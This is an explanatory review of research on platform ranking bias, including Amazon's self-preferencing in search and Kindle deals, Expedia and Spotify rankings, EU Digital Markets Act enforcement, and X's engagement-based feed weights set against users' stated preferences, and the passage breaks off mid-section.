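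JT Meng, a former manager of Amazon's house brands, told The Markup that employees had once used "search seeding" to copy a competitor's search ranking to a new Amazon product. The new product then appeared directly below that competitor for six months or longer, and dropped when employees turned the seeding off. Meng said that Amazon no longer allowed this by the time he left in 2016.

### Real shoppers' searches

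Amazon can tailor search results to each customer, and searches from a logged-out browser in one city don't capture this. Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay (2023), in *Self-Preferencing at Amazon*, therefore recruited frequent Amazon shoppers to install a browser extension that recorded what they saw. The data cover 184 people, 3,019 searches and 228,281 results from 2022. About a fifth of the searches returned at least one Amazon brand.

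They ran the rank regression described above, including price this time. They also measured how closely each product's title matched the search terms. The table shows how many places higher Amazon brands and sponsored products appeared than other products.

| Comparison | Amazon brands | Sponsored products | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same search only | 6.2 | 7.1 | 87% |
| Same search and same visible features | 3.8 | 6.6 | 59% |
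| As above, without special carousels | 3.2 | 6.0 | 53% |
| Same search and features, only searches with an Amazon brand | 2.9 | 8.3 | 35% |

Visible features account for more than a third of the raw advantage. In searches that returned an Amazon brand, Amazon's products cost $26 on average, compared with $38 for the others, and had more than twice as many reviews. Brand familiarity does not seem to explain the rest. When the researchers added an indicator for 86 well-known brands, such as Duracell and Heinz, the Amazon advantage barely changed, and the well-known brands had no statistically clear advantage.

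Farronato and colleagues put the effect of being an Amazon brand at 30% to 60% of the effect of sponsorship. The low end comes from a separate regression on whether a product reached the top ten, where being an Amazon brand added 2.8 percentage points and sponsorship added 9.8. Sponsorship is a helpful benchmark because sellers pay for it, but its estimated effect also changes. Between the second and fourth rows of the table, the advantage of Amazon brands shrinks by about a quarter while that of sponsored products grows by about a quarter.

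### What the researcher cannot see

Amazon knows how often people click, buy and return each product. Farronato and colleagues acknowledge that click and purchase rates, which they could not observe, might justify the higher positions. If Amazon Basics batteries sold better than others with the same visible features, an algorithm that ranked purely by purchase rate would put them first without any information about who owns the brand. A rank regression would still find an advantage for Amazon, so what it measures is a sum:

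measured advantage = favouritism + effect of unseen differences

The second term may well be large. In the regressions by Farronato and colleagues, the search effects and the indicators for Amazon brands and sponsorship explained 48.9% of the variation in rank. Adding price, ratings, delivery and all the other visible features raised this only to 51.6%. Most of what determines the order within a search is therefore missing from the data.

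If shoppers instead return Amazon's products more often, the second term is negative and the regression understates favouritism. Controlling for reviews creates a similar problem, because a product that Amazon has promoted for years will have sold more and collected more reviews. The regression would then treat the result of past favouritism as a legitimate reason for a high rank. Sales data would allow a different test, based on how products perform after ranking, but platforms rarely share such data.

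### A sudden change in October 2023

Waldfogel (2024), in *Amazon self-preferencing in the face of heightened antitrust scrutiny*, avoided part of this problem by studying a change over time. He ran 100 common searches every week on 22 of Amazon's national sites from late June 2023 to March 2024, and collected more than 8 million listings from the first three pages of results. After controlling for price, ratings, Prime eligibility and sponsorship, he found that Amazon's brands ranked about 30 places higher than other products until October 2023, and about 20 places higher afterwards.

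Neither number is a reliable measure of favouritism. Farronato and colleagues, using different searches and more controls, had found an advantage of about four places. However, if the unseen differences stayed the same, they cancel out when one number is subtracted from the other:

before: 30 = earlier favouritism + unseen differences

after: 20 = later favouritism + unseen differences

Favouritism therefore fell by 10 places, however large the unseen differences are. The assumption is plausible over a few weeks, since shoppers are unlikely to have suddenly stopped liking Amazon's batteries. A general revision of the algorithm would probably have moved other brands too, but the positions of brands such as Logitech and Ziploc hardly changed. An earlier version of the study, *Amazon Self-preferencing in the Shadow of the Digital Markets Act* (2024), made this comparison with 142 other popular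 brands. The subtraction would still be misleading if Amazon had given less weight to some unseen feature that its own products have to an unusual degree.

Only about a quarter of the change came from the same products appearing lower down. The rest came from Amazon products dropping out of the first three pages. Amazon was closing dozens of its house brands at the time, so Waldfogel checked the Amazon products still on sale. The share of these that appeared in the results fell from nearly 55% to about 45%, while the share for other companies' products stayed at roughly 57%.

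The timing suggests that Amazon was responding to regulators, but not which one. On 6 September 2023, the European Union (EU) designated Amazon a "gatekeeper", a status that brings a ban on self-preferencing. Later that month, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US competition and consumer regulator, sued the company. The advantage shrank in Europe, the United States and elsewhere, so the change was not specific to the EU.

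Waldfogel's evidence also does not establish whether Amazon's brands deserve their remaining 20-place advantage. In March 2024 Amazon reported to the EU that its ranking worked "in an unbiased manner". If that was true, the 20 places reflect unseen differences between products, and Amazon had been favouring its brands by about 10 places before October. Alternatively, the earlier ranking may have been neutral, and Amazon may since have pushed its own products below the position they merit. Waldfogel accepts that shoppers may have been better off before the change.

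### Hiding Amazon's brands from shoppers

In *Vertical Integration and Consumer Choice* (2025), Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay tested the effect on shoppers in a field experiment. They recruited frequent Amazon shoppers between mid-June and early October 2023, largely before the change that Waldfogel recorded. A browser extension randomly assigned each person to one of three groups. The first group saw Amazon's normal pages. For the second, the extension removed Amazon's brands and moved the remaining products up to fill the gaps. For the third, it removed the same number of products at random, to test whether any effect came just from having fewer options.

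Each participant searched Amazon for six everyday items, such as batteries, socks and laundry detergent, and added one product of each kind to a wishlist. To encourage careful choices, the researchers bought one wishlist item for every third participant and gave them the rest of $50 as a gift card. In all, 1,549 people completed the task. The extension kept running for another eight weeks.

In product categories where Amazon has its own brands, 9% of the choices in the normal group were Amazon brands, compared with 2% in the group that could not see them in search. The products that people chose were otherwise much alike:

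| Average chosen product | Normal pages | Amazon brands hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $21.16 | $20.58 |
| Star rating | 4.60 | 4.60 |
| Number of reviews | 27,718 | 19,085 |

Only the number of reviews differed clearly. People did not search more or visit other retailers more often when Amazon's brands were missing. Satisfaction was similar among the 158 people who received a product and later rated it, though a sample of that size could have revealed only a large difference.

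These results suggest that shoppers can easily replace Amazon's brands, but they don't measure how much shoppers would lose without them. To estimate that loss, the researchers fitted a choice model to the wishlists, a conditional logit with weights that vary between people. The model includes each product's position. Hiding products helps to estimate the effect of position, because a product that moves from fifth to fourth place when the extension hides the one above it is no better than before. A product's original and displayed positions had almost equal weight, so about half of the link between position and choice reflects quality missing from the other data, and half comes from position itself. By these estimates, moving from ninth to fourth place raises a product's chance of being chosen about as much as a $1.30 price cut.

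In the model, removing Amazon's brands lowered consumer surplus (the value that shoppers get from a purchase beyond what they pay) by an estimated 5.5%, from $3.22 to $3.04 per search. About a tenth of the loss came from other sellers raising their prices. Removing the same number of random products lowered consumer surplus by 3.2%, which means that much of the 5.5% loss would follow from any reduction in choice.

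The dollar figures and percentages are less certain than the substitution results because they depend on assumptions that the experiment did not test. The researchers had no random variation in price, so they chose an average price sensitivity that matched sellers' reported profit margins, with a 1% price rise reducing a product's sales by about 5%. They also used visits to other retailers' websites to estimate how often people would buy nothing on Amazon.

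### Why demotion did not help

The researchers next simulated a ban on self-preferencing. In the new data, Amazon's brands ranked about four places higher than products with the same visible features. Moving them down four places in the model lowered consumer surplus by 0.33%, or about one cent per search. The researchers then accounted for each product's unseen appeal, estimated from people's choices. Amazon's brands still ranked about two places too high, but moving them down two places also lowered consumer surplus slightly.

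Differences in shoppers' tastes explain this result. On average, shoppers valued an Amazon brand about as much as a lesser-known brand with the same features, but households with children and people who had bought Amazon's brands before valued them more. When Amazon's products move down, these shoppers have to look further for something they like, while the others gain little because they like the products that move up about as much as Amazon's. A ranking that suits the average shopper can therefore leave shoppers as a whole slightly worse off.

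A simulated loss of one cent is too small to show that demotion hurts anyone. The more useful finding is that demotion produced no gain in the simulation, as one would expect it to if the high placement had been harming shoppers. It is therefore risky to treat a measured advantage as a measure of harm, because an advantage of two or four places can be real favouritism and still do shoppers almost no harm when good substitutes are close by.

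Other sellers can lose even if shoppers do not, because other products move down when Amazon's brands move up the rankings. The simulation also covers only the short run and ignores products that never reach the market. Brandon Fuhrmann, a kitchenware seller, told The Markup that he dropped a plan for new dishware after realising that most of his competition would come from Amazon brands. If many sellers do the same, shoppers lose options, and experiments on existing products cannot measure that loss.

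One of the three researchers, Andrey Fradkin, became an Amazon employee on 11 August 2025, six days after they first submitted the paper for circulation. The researchers disclose this in the paper and state that they conceived and completed the research before his appointment. Boston University and Harvard Business School funded the work. The researchers registered their plan for the experimental comparisons in advance, which limits the scope for selective reporting. The plan did not cover the choice model, which produced both the 5.5% figure and the result on demotion.

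### The law in late 2026

Article 6(5) of the EU's Digital Markets Act bans gatekeepers, the large platforms that other businesses depend on to reach customers, from favouring their own services and products in rankings. The first gatekeepers, including Amazon and Google's parent company Alphabet, had to comply from March 2024.

On 23 July 2026 the European Commission fined Google €460 million for breaking this rule on Google Search (*Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act*, 2026). The rest of the €890 million concerned Google's app store. The decision, *Case DMA.100193* (2026), covers Google's services for comparing products, flights, trains and hotels, as well as maps, translation, sports results and games. The Commission gave Google 60 days to comply and noted that the company had already begun testing changes.

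The legal test differs from the economists' test. According to PPC Land's *Google faces cease-and-desist orders on nine services in EU search decision* (2026), the Commission asked whether Google shows a separate service of its own in the results, whether third parties offer similar services there, and whether Google treats its own more favourably. Favourable treatment includes pictures, filters and other display features as well as position. Alphabet objected that the Commission had no evidence of harm to users or competitors, but the Commission replied that the law does not require it. A result like the one on demotion would therefore not be a defence.

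The same rule would be harder to apply to Amazon's product list. Anyone can see that Google gives its own hotel search a map and filters that competing sites do not get. But before treating an average lead of four places for Amazon's batteries over similar ones as evidence of favouritism, the regulator would have to rule out that they ranked higher on merit.

In the United States, the FTC's 2023 complaint alleges, among other things, that Amazon biases its search results towards its own products over ones that it "knows are of better quality". Rhodes (2026), in *Price Fixing*, reported on 30 November that a judge in Seattle would hear the case without a jury from 29 March 2027. That date may change. Law360's *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials* describes a dispute over whether to postpone the trial, because a California judge has called the January start of another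 trial against Amazon unrealistic. The FTC would have to use Amazon's own records to prove that the company knew the other products were better, since search results show only the order that Amazon chose.

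## Kindle, Expedia and Spotify: estimating whom the ranking serves

Regressions on Amazon's search results cannot separate favouritism from good qualities missing from the data. Sales figures can help, because a product's hidden appeal affects its sales. *A Framework for Detection, Measurement, and Welfare Analysis of Platform Bias* (Reimers and Waldfogel, 2024) builds a model of ranking around this idea and applies it to Amazon's daily ebook deals, Expedia's hotel searches and Spotify's playlists of new songs. The model also estimates how far a ranking serves buyers, sellers or the platform itself.

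### A ranking with three weights

The first part of the model describes consumers. It gives product j, in place rⱼ of the list (1 is the top), this utility:

uⱼ = δⱼ + γrⱼ + εⱼ

Here δⱼ is the product's quality, meaning how much consumers like it given its price, and εⱼ is the random part of the logit model. The number γ is negative, so a product loses utility with each place it drops. Consumers can also buy nothing.

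The second part describes the platform, which sorts products by an index:

Iⱼ = κ₁ × ln(priceⱼ) + κ₂ × δⱼ + ψ × favouredⱼ

"Favoured" equals 1 for products that the platform may prefer, such as its own, and 0 for all others.

Consumers do best when the weight on price, κ₁, is zero. Quality already includes a penalty for high prices, so any extra weight on price moves expensive products up for the sellers' benefit. A lower position reduces every product's chances by the same proportion, so it does the least damage when given to the products people want least.

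Ranking with equal weights on price and quality maximises or nearly maximises revenue. In a logit model, a product's sales are proportional to exp(δ), apart from the effects of its position and its competitors. Its revenue is therefore proportional to price × exp(δ), whose logarithm is ln(price) + δ. The rule is not exact, because moving one product up also takes sales from others. When Reimers and Waldfogel swapped neighbouring ebooks in lists sorted by this rule, revenue rose in only 6 of 3,800 cases, and by less than 0.001%.

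Weights on price between these two extremes trade off consumers' interests against sellers'. The resulting rankings form a frontier, along which one side can gain only if the other loses. A weight on favoured products moves the ranking off the frontier, which Reimers and Waldfogel define as bias.

Suppose a platform lists three ebooks, A, B and C, and publishes C itself. It keeps 20% of the price of A and B, and the whole price of C. To maximise its own income, it should rank the books by its share × price × exp(δ), which gives C a bonus of ln(1 / 0.2), or about 1.61, on the log scale.

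| Ebook | Price | exp(δ) | δ | ln(price) + δ | With ψ = 1.61 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $3 | 0.6 | −0.51 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| B | $6 | 0.4 | −0.92 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| C | $3 | 0.2 | −1.61 | −0.51 | 1.10 |

If each step down the list halves a book's exp(δ), the order A, B, C gives the values 0.6, 0.2 and 0.05. Buying nothing has the value 1, so the chance that a visitor buys A is 0.6 / 1.85, or 32%. The same calculation gives the results for every 100 visitors:

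| Ranking by | Order | Buyers | Total sales | Platform's income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality only | A, B, C | 46 | $170 | $41 |
| Quality and price equally | B, A, C | 43 | $197 | $46 |
| The same, plus the bonus for C | C, B, A | 35 | $145 | $60 |

In this model, consumers' benefit rises with the number of buyers. The ranking with the bonus is worse than both other rankings for consumers and for total sales, and only the platform gains from it.

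### Comparing sales at the same rank

The outcome-based test compares how well products sell once the platform has ranked them. Two products in the same position should have roughly the same index value. If their prices are equal and the platform favours neither, their quality must be about equal, and they should sell about equally well. If the platform's own products sell less than others in the same position, the platform ranked them too high.

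Researchers regress the logarithm of sales on a separate constant for each place in the ranking, the logarithm of price and an indicator for the favoured group. A negative coefficient on the indicator is evidence of favouritism. *Playlisting Favorites* (Aguiar, Waldfogel and Waldfogel, 2021) compares this to testing a firm's scoring of job applicants for bias. If the women hired outperform the men with the same score, the scoring was biased against women.

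A rank regression can mistake unobserved quality for favouritism, but the outcome-based test is much less prone to this error. If Amazon's batteries last longer than others and the researcher's data do not record battery life, the longer life still raises sales. The batteries then sell as well as the products ranked next to them, so the test shows no gap.

Reimers and Waldfogel compared the two methods on simulated lists of 50 products. The simulated platform had data on two features that affected sales, only one of which the researcher could see, and it gave its own products bonuses or penalties of various sizes. Across all settings, the outcome-based test was correct in 98% of cases and the rank regression in 78%. When the platform favoured nobody, the rank regression was correct only 13% of the time. The simulation suits the outcome-based test because the platform ranked by expected sales,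 which is what the test measures. A real platform might also consider returns or repeat custom.

The test requires sales data, which regulators can demand but outside researchers rarely get. It also assumes that a given rank helps both groups of products equally. Estimating how many places too high a product was ranked, or what the error cost, requires knowing the causal effect of rank on sales.

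For example, suppose sales fall 10% from each place to the next, and the platform's own book sells 20% less than other books do in the same place. Dividing 20 by 10 suggests that the book is two places too high. But if half of the decline occurs because fewer people look further down, quality falls by only 5% per place, and the book would have to drop about four places to be among books of similar quality.

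### Expedia's randomly ordered hotels

Expedia's data show how to measure this effect in people. In 2013 the company released records of 399,342 hotel searches for a data-mining competition. It had ordered the hotels randomly in 121,545 of them, so any advantage of the top places in these lists must come from position alone. The same method works for other choosers, including AI shopping agents.

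*The Power of Rankings* (Ursu, 2018) used data from this experiment and found that position affected which hotels people looked at. In the randomly ordered lists, hotels in the first five places were about 6 percentage points more likely to be clicked than those below twentieth place. Once someone had clicked on a hotel, though, its position made no difference to whether they booked it. People therefore seem to favour the top of a list mainly because they see it first. Ursu estimated the average position effect at $1.92, lower than earlier estimates from non-randomised lists.

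Reimers and Waldfogel used the random lists to measure how a hotel's position affects bookings. Each place further down the list lowered a hotel's chance of being booked by 0.04 percentage points. This is a sizeable effect, because a hotel's average chance was only about 0.6%, and just 12.5% of the random-order searches ended in a booking.

Amazon and Spotify had not randomised their lists, so Reimers and Waldfogel relied on items that appeared at several ranks. Some ebooks were on Amazon's list on more than one day, and Spotify often ranked the same song differently in different countries. This evidence is weaker than a random order would provide, because Amazon may move a book up on a day when it expects more demand for it.

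### What the two tests found

Amazon's Kindle Daily Deal page promotes about 50 ebooks a day, including some that Amazon publishes. Reimers and Waldfogel collected 76 days of these lists between April and July 2022 and obtained sales estimates from Bookstat, a data company. On average, Amazon's own books appeared in position 17.5 and the others in position 26.5, although Amazon's sold fewer than half as many copies.

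Expedia does not own hotels, so the researchers tested whether it treated chain hotels differently from independent ones. For Spotify, they compared songs from the major record labels, which own part of the company, with songs from independent labels. The data came from New Music Friday, a set of playlists on which Spotify's staff rank 50 new songs each week in each country.

| Platform and group | Rank regression | Outcome-based test |
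|---|---|---|
| Kindle: Amazon's own books | About 5 places too high | Sold 50% less than others in the same place |
| Expedia: chain hotels | 0.6 places too low | 0.8 percentage points more likely to be booked; about 1.8 places too low |
| Spotify: major-label songs | 1.2 places too high | About 47% more streams than others in the same place; about 4 places too low |

For Kindle, both tests suggest that Amazon favoured its own books, but the size of the advantage is very uncertain. Reimers and Waldfogel converted the sales gap into ranks and found that an Amazon book's rank number should have been 43 times as large, which would put almost any of them last. The figure is exp(0.714 / 0.190), where 0.190 measures how fast quality declines down the list. Varying that slope by two standard errors either way gives multiples from about 24 to 100.

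The sales data are also imperfect, because Bookstat infers sales from Amazon's bestseller ranks and may not separate purchases from loans through the Kindle Unlimited subscription. Nearly all of Amazon's own titles are available through that subscription, but only some of the others are, so part of the measured gap could come from counting loans as sales.

The Spotify results contradict each other. This could be because major-label songs were more popular than their measured features would predict, and the curators only partly accounted for that extra popularity when ranking them. The songs would then rank higher than the rank regression predicts but lower than their eventual success justified.

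### Spotify's curators

New Music Friday suits an outcome-based test because each song keeps its rank for the seven days it stays on the list. The original study by Aguiar and colleagues covered 14,747 entries in the top 20, from 26 countries in 2017. The curators were good at picking hits. Over 80% of the songs ranked first reached the country's 200 most-streamed songs, compared with about a quarter of those ranked tenth. About half of the link between rank and streams was the effect of the rank itself.

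At the same rank, independent songs had fewer streams than major-label songs, and songs by women had fewer than songs by men. Aguiar and colleagues put the ranking advantage at about two places for independent songs and 1.4 for songs by women. Reimers and Waldfogel's estimate for label type is larger, at about four places, mainly because they first removed the part of the decline in streams that rank itself caused, as in the book example.

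The study also estimated how much the curators valued each kind of song. If an independent song in second place gets 70,000 streams and a major-label song in third gets 98,000, the curator is acting as if each independent stream were worth at least 1.4 major-label streams. This method put the weight on independent streams between 1.40 and 1.45, and the weight on streams of songs by women between 1.08 and 1.17.

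Another possible explanation for the gap is that major labels advertise their songs more, which would raise streams after the curators chose them. Aguiar and colleagues repeated the test using only first-week streams, and also controlled for the followers of other playlists that carried each song. The gap remained, although these controls only partly capture advertising outside Spotify.

The direction of the bias is surprising because people in the industry had worried that Spotify would favour its part-owners. Aguiar and colleagues speculate that the company was responding to this criticism or wanted to weaken the major labels before negotiating royalties with them. A later study, *Platform Power Struggle* (Aguiar, Waldfogel and Zeijen, 2024), fits the second explanation. The independent labels' share of new-music promotion rose from 38% in late 2017 to 55% in early 2020, while the major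 labels' share of Spotify's royalty payments reportedly declined. Neither study includes direct evidence of the company's motive.

The test takes listeners' tastes as given. If listeners are prejudiced against songs by women and a curator ranks those songs lower for that reason, the test will show no bias.

### Estimated weights and costs

Reimers and Waldfogel also estimated the weights in the platform's index for Kindle and Expedia, where they had prices. The table shows the first two weights as ratios to the weight on quality, since only ratios can be compared between platforms. Spotify's subscribers don't pay per song, so the model does not apply to Spotify.

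| | Kindle | Expedia |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on ln(price), relative to quality | 0.20 | 0.66 |
| Weight on Amazon's books or chain hotels, relative to quality | 0.66 | −0.17 |
| Effect on the group's average place | 23.6 places better | 0.8 places worse |
| Consumer surplus lost through bias | 3.3% | 0.06% |
| Revenue lost through bias | 5.3% | 0.23% |

Amazon ranked its own ebooks as if their appeal were almost twice what it was (exp(0.66) is about 1.9). Removing this bonus would help both readers and sellers, whereas demoting Amazon's brands in a simulation of product search did not benefit shoppers. Expedia's treatment of hotel chains did almost no harm.

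On both Amazon and Expedia, the weight on price was positive but smaller than the weight on quality, so the rankings fall between what would be best for consumers and what would be best for sellers. Without the bias, Amazon's ranking would have achieved 98.9% of the highest possible consumer surplus and 90.2% of the highest possible revenue. Expedia's would have achieved 97.6% and 87.8%.

These weights are less reliable than they look, because Reimers and Waldfogel estimated each item's quality partly from its rank and then used that quality to explain the rank. They reasoned that a high rank may reflect something good that the platform knows about and the data omit. However, this means the large weight on quality is partly a result of how they measured it. They describe their results as more illustrative of the method than informative about the platforms.

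### Objections to the model

The simple logit assumes that one step down the list has the same effect on every product. But in *Examining the Impact of Ranking on Consumer Behavior and Search Engine Revenue*, Ghose, Ipeirotis and Li (2014) found that a poor position did more harm to higher-class hotels, while hotels with low customer ratings were more likely to benefit from a place at the top. If position affects chain and independent hotels differently, the two groups will sell differently in the same place even on an unbiased site. The welfare figures also depend on treating position as part of a product's utility, but Ursu's results suggest that it mostly affects what people notice.

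The model also treats revenue as profit, which is correct only if an extra sale costs the seller nothing. This is reasonable for ebooks but not for hotel rooms. Suppose two equally attractive rooms are each priced at $100 a night, and a night's stay costs the hotel $20 for one and $60 for the other. Before commission, sellers as a group gain twice as much from a booking of the first room, but a site that charges 15% earns $15 either way. A platform that charges everyone the same commission can therefore depart from the frontier. Reimers and Waldfogel assumed that chain and independent hotels have similar costs, but they could not check this.

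A third assumption is that sellers would keep their prices the same if the ranking changed. Reimers and Waldfogel support this by pointing out that the relative prices of Amazon's brands did not change when those brands fell in the search results in 2023. This is useful evidence about Amazon's own pricing over a few months. Other sellers might still change their prices over several years, especially if a fairer ranking brought new competitors into the market.

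There is also no agreement on what an unbiased ranking is. Under Reimers and Waldfogel's definition, every point on the frontier is unbiased, so a site could push expensive products at its customers' expense and still count as unbiased. Traditional shops often give their own brands the best shelves, and few people object. Reimers and Waldfogel acknowledge this and leave open whether the bias they measure is harmful enough to ban.

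*The Self-Preferencing Prohibition as a Fairness Provision* (Haupt, 2026) instead starts from the wording of the EU's Digital Markets Act. Under Haupt's definition, ownership may affect a product's rank only by changing how many people are predicted to click on it or buy it. Amazon may rank its own batteries higher if shoppers prefer them, but two products with the same prediction must have the same chance of a given place.

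Haupt also warns that a difference in outcomes at the same rank does not alone prove bias, because the products may differ in appeal in ways the researcher cannot see. Reimers and Waldfogel would reply that the platform should have ranked the more appealing product higher. Whether that reply holds depends largely on what the platform could have known. If Spotify's curators simply underestimated major-label songs, the outcome-based test would still count the error as bias.

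To settle such questions, Haupt proposes that platforms randomise the ranking for a small share of visits, such as 0.01%, and use the results to predict how well each product would sell in each position. An auditor could then check whether the normal ranking follows these predictions. Features that closely track ownership, such as whether Amazon ships the product, could feed into the predictions but would not be allowed to affect the ranking directly. The platform would publish the threshold for "closely", and a lenient threshold would weaken the test.

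The two definitions can classify the same list differently. Amazon's own ebooks cost $2.26 on average and the others $4.17, so price is correlated with ownership. Reimers and Waldfogel allow the ranking to weight price, while Haupt's procedure might forbid it. *Does it Matter if Competition is Fair or on the Merits?* questions the whole approach, arguing that the usual criteria for fairness and merit do not reliably show whether self-preferencing strengthens or weakens competition, an effect that depends on the facts of each case.

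### Whether people notice

Expedia did not tell travellers when it shuffled the hotels, so they may have kept trusting the top of the list. In *Consumer Choice between Recommendation Algorithms*, Schleef (2026) tested whether people can tell a ranking that serves only them from one that also serves the platform. Nobody outside a platform can observe its objective or its customers' exact preferences, so he built an experiment in which he knew both.

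The 284 participants, all from the United States, chose between lotteries that paid $0, $5 or $10 with different probabilities. Schleef measured each person's attitude to risk by asking what guaranteed amount they would find as good as an even chance of $10 or nothing. He then used the answer to rank lotteries for that person with two algorithms. The first ranked them by their value to the participant, and the second by that value minus the lottery's expected cost to an imaginary platform. A cautious person might like a near-certain $5 as much as a risky lottery that pays $6 on average, and the second algorithm would rank the near-certain $5 first because it costs the platform less.

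Each participant made ten choices with each algorithm, from lists of ten lotteries. Participants saw the algorithms labelled only as "Algorithm 1" and "Algorithm 2", with no explanation of how they differed. With the second algorithm, people chose lotteries that paid $0.70 less on average. Allowing for their attitudes to risk, they were $0.57 worse off per round. Risk-neutral people lost the most, because they cared only about the average payout and the platform gained only by reducing it.

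Participants then received $1, which they could spend on a better chance of having the algorithm they preferred for ten more rounds. On average they paid $0.14 towards the algorithm that served only them. The amount someone paid was almost unrelated to how much they had gained from it. Schleef concludes that letting consumers choose between recommendation algorithms may not be enough to protect them.

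The payments are rather weak evidence for this, because even a participant who understood both algorithms perfectly would have had no financial reason to pay anything. Raising the chance of getting the better algorithm from 50% to 100% cost the full $1, so paying made sense only if that algorithm was worth at least $2 more than the other. The difference in payouts was smaller than that for every attitude to risk.

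The choices are more informative. Participants took the top lottery 45% of the time with the first algorithm and 21% of the time with the second. Anyone who compared the ten lotteries would pick the top one less often when it was worse, even if they didn't distrust the second algorithm. Someone who had learned to trust the first algorithm could have saved time by taking its top suggestion, but participants spent about 18 seconds per choice with either algorithm.

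## Social media feeds: engagement compared with what users say they want

Schleef could judge his two algorithms because he had first measured what each participant wanted. Social media platforms seldom ask users what they want. They make their money from advertising and want people to keep using the site, but, as *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* points out, that goal does not determine which post to show a given user at a given moment. Most platforms therefore rank posts by predicted engagement. They treat a like, a reply or a long look as a revealed preference, meaning a sign that the user wanted to see the post. Researchers can check this assumption by asking the same users what they would like to see.

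### How X scores a post

X scores each post with the weighted sum that Bekavac and Mayer found in its code. With P for the predicted probability that a particular user will take an action, and w for the weight on that action, it is:

score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(reply) + … + wₙ × P(report)

Twitter, now X, published a set of weights in 2023. The later code that Bekavac and Mayer examined had only zeros in their place. X added the working values on 13 August 2026, as Antipov (2026) reported in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an independent reading of that release, the system makes about 60 predictions for each post.

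| Predicted action | Weight in 2023 | Weight in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 | 1 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 |
| Asking to see less, muting, blocking | −74 for all three together | −43.2, −58.8, −31.2 |
| Report | −369 | −234 |

Accounts of the 2023 reply weight differ. *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, from New York University's research centre CSMaP, relays a reading in which a reply is worth 27 reposts, while other researchers put it at up to 27 likes, half as much. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* reports that Twitter revised the file once soon after releasing it, which may explain the difference. The table uses the lower value. The largest positive weight in 2023 was 75, for a reply that the post's author then engaged with. In the 2026 list, copying a post's link has a weight of 20.

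Two invented posts show how the formula works with the 2026 weights:

| Post | Like | Reply | Report | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday photo | 10% × 0.5 = 0.050 | 0.5% × 5 = 0.025 | 0.001% × −234 = −0.002 | 0.073 |
| Political insult | 3% × 0.5 = 0.015 | 4% × 5 = 0.200 | 0.05% × −234 = −0.117 | 0.098 |

The insult comes first because the model predicts that this user will reply to it. Under the 2023 weights, it would lead by much more, about 0.37 to 0.11. If the predicted chance of a report doubled to 0.1%, the insult's score would fall below zero under the 2026 weights.

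*A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains that the weights in X's ranking formula multiply the predicted probabilities that one viewer will take each action, not the number of likes or reports a post has already received. The claim that one report cancels 468 likes, which spread online, is therefore wrong. It comes from dividing the size of the report weight (234) by the like weight (0.5). The weights also allow for how common each action is. Reports are so rare that their predicted probability needs a large multiplier to have any effect. For the same reason, the higher weight on muting than on blocking does not mean that X considers muting the worse sign.

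After computing the sum, the system makes several adjustments. A second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score and a third keeps 43.75%. The system can move one post from a little-known author up to around fifteenth place, and a later step may rearrange posts so that advertisements appear next to suitable content. xAI wrote in *X For You Feed Algorithm* (2026), its notes to the May release, that it had removed "every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics", but the August code still contains a fair number of hand-chosen rules.

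### What the published code leaves out

X's weights count an expected reply ten times as heavily as an expected like, but they don't show which posts the model predicts people will reply to. Those predictions depend on what the model learned from users' behaviour, and X has published neither the full model nor the data. The May release included a miniature, two-layer version. A preference for angry or partisan posts could come entirely from the predictions, like the booking site's preference for photographs.

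Outsiders also cannot confirm that X runs the code it publishes. In January 2026 Elon Musk, X's owner, promised a new release every four weeks (PPC Land, *X's algorithm source code drops*). In July he promised to publish the whole codebase and invite third parties to check it against the running system (TechNews, *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開*, 2026). Hutchinson noted that Musk's earlier offers of transparency had fallen short (*Elon Musk says he will open-source X codebase*, 2026). Without such a check, the weights in the file are X's own account of its ranking, and the company can change them at any time.

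### Asking users about their own timelines

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, studied the tweets that Twitter's algorithm selected for users and asked those users about them. In February 2023 they recruited 806 US Twitter users through an online platform for paid surveys. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that the algorithm would have shown each person, covering the screen so that nobody saw them early. At the same time, the researchers collected the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed.

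Participants then rated all the tweets from both timelines together, in random order. For each tweet, they rated how angry, sad, anxious or happy its author was, and how it made them feel. If a tweet was political, they also judged how far left or right it leaned, whether it expressed hostility towards a political out-group, and whether it changed their opinion of either side. Finally, they said whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter.

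The table shows how the algorithm's tweets differed from the chronological ones. The differences are in standard deviations, a measure of how much the chronological tweets varied among themselves. In a bell-shaped distribution, a shift of 0.47 standard deviations would move an average tweet to about the 68th percentile.

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by authors | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by authors, political tweets only | +0.75 |
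| Hostility towards a political out-group | +0.24 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Anger felt by readers | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by readers | +0.12 |
| Readers' opinion of the other political side | −0.17 |
| Readers' wish to see such tweets | +0.06 |
| Readers' wish to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

The researchers had registered these comparisons in advance, and the results for tweet content were similar when the language model GPT-4 labelled the tweets. One prediction failed, which was that the algorithm would make readers happier and less angry, sad or anxious. The researchers had expected this because platforms test whether their algorithms bring users back, but readers reported more of all four emotions.

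The last two rows are the most relevant to the algorithm's objective. Twitter's internal tests had shown that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm than with a chronological feed, so it did raise engagement. Yet users liked the tweets it chose only slightly more than those in the chronological feed, and they liked the political tweets it chose less than the chronological ones. A chronological feed involves no prediction of what a reader wants, so a lead of 0.06 over it is a poor result for a personalised system.

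### Ranking by stated preference

Milli and colleagues then built a third timeline from the same answers. They scored each of a person's roughly 20 tweets 1 if the person wanted to see such tweets, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they did not, and kept the top ten. This list was bound to do well on stated preference, but they wanted to know how it would affect their other measures.

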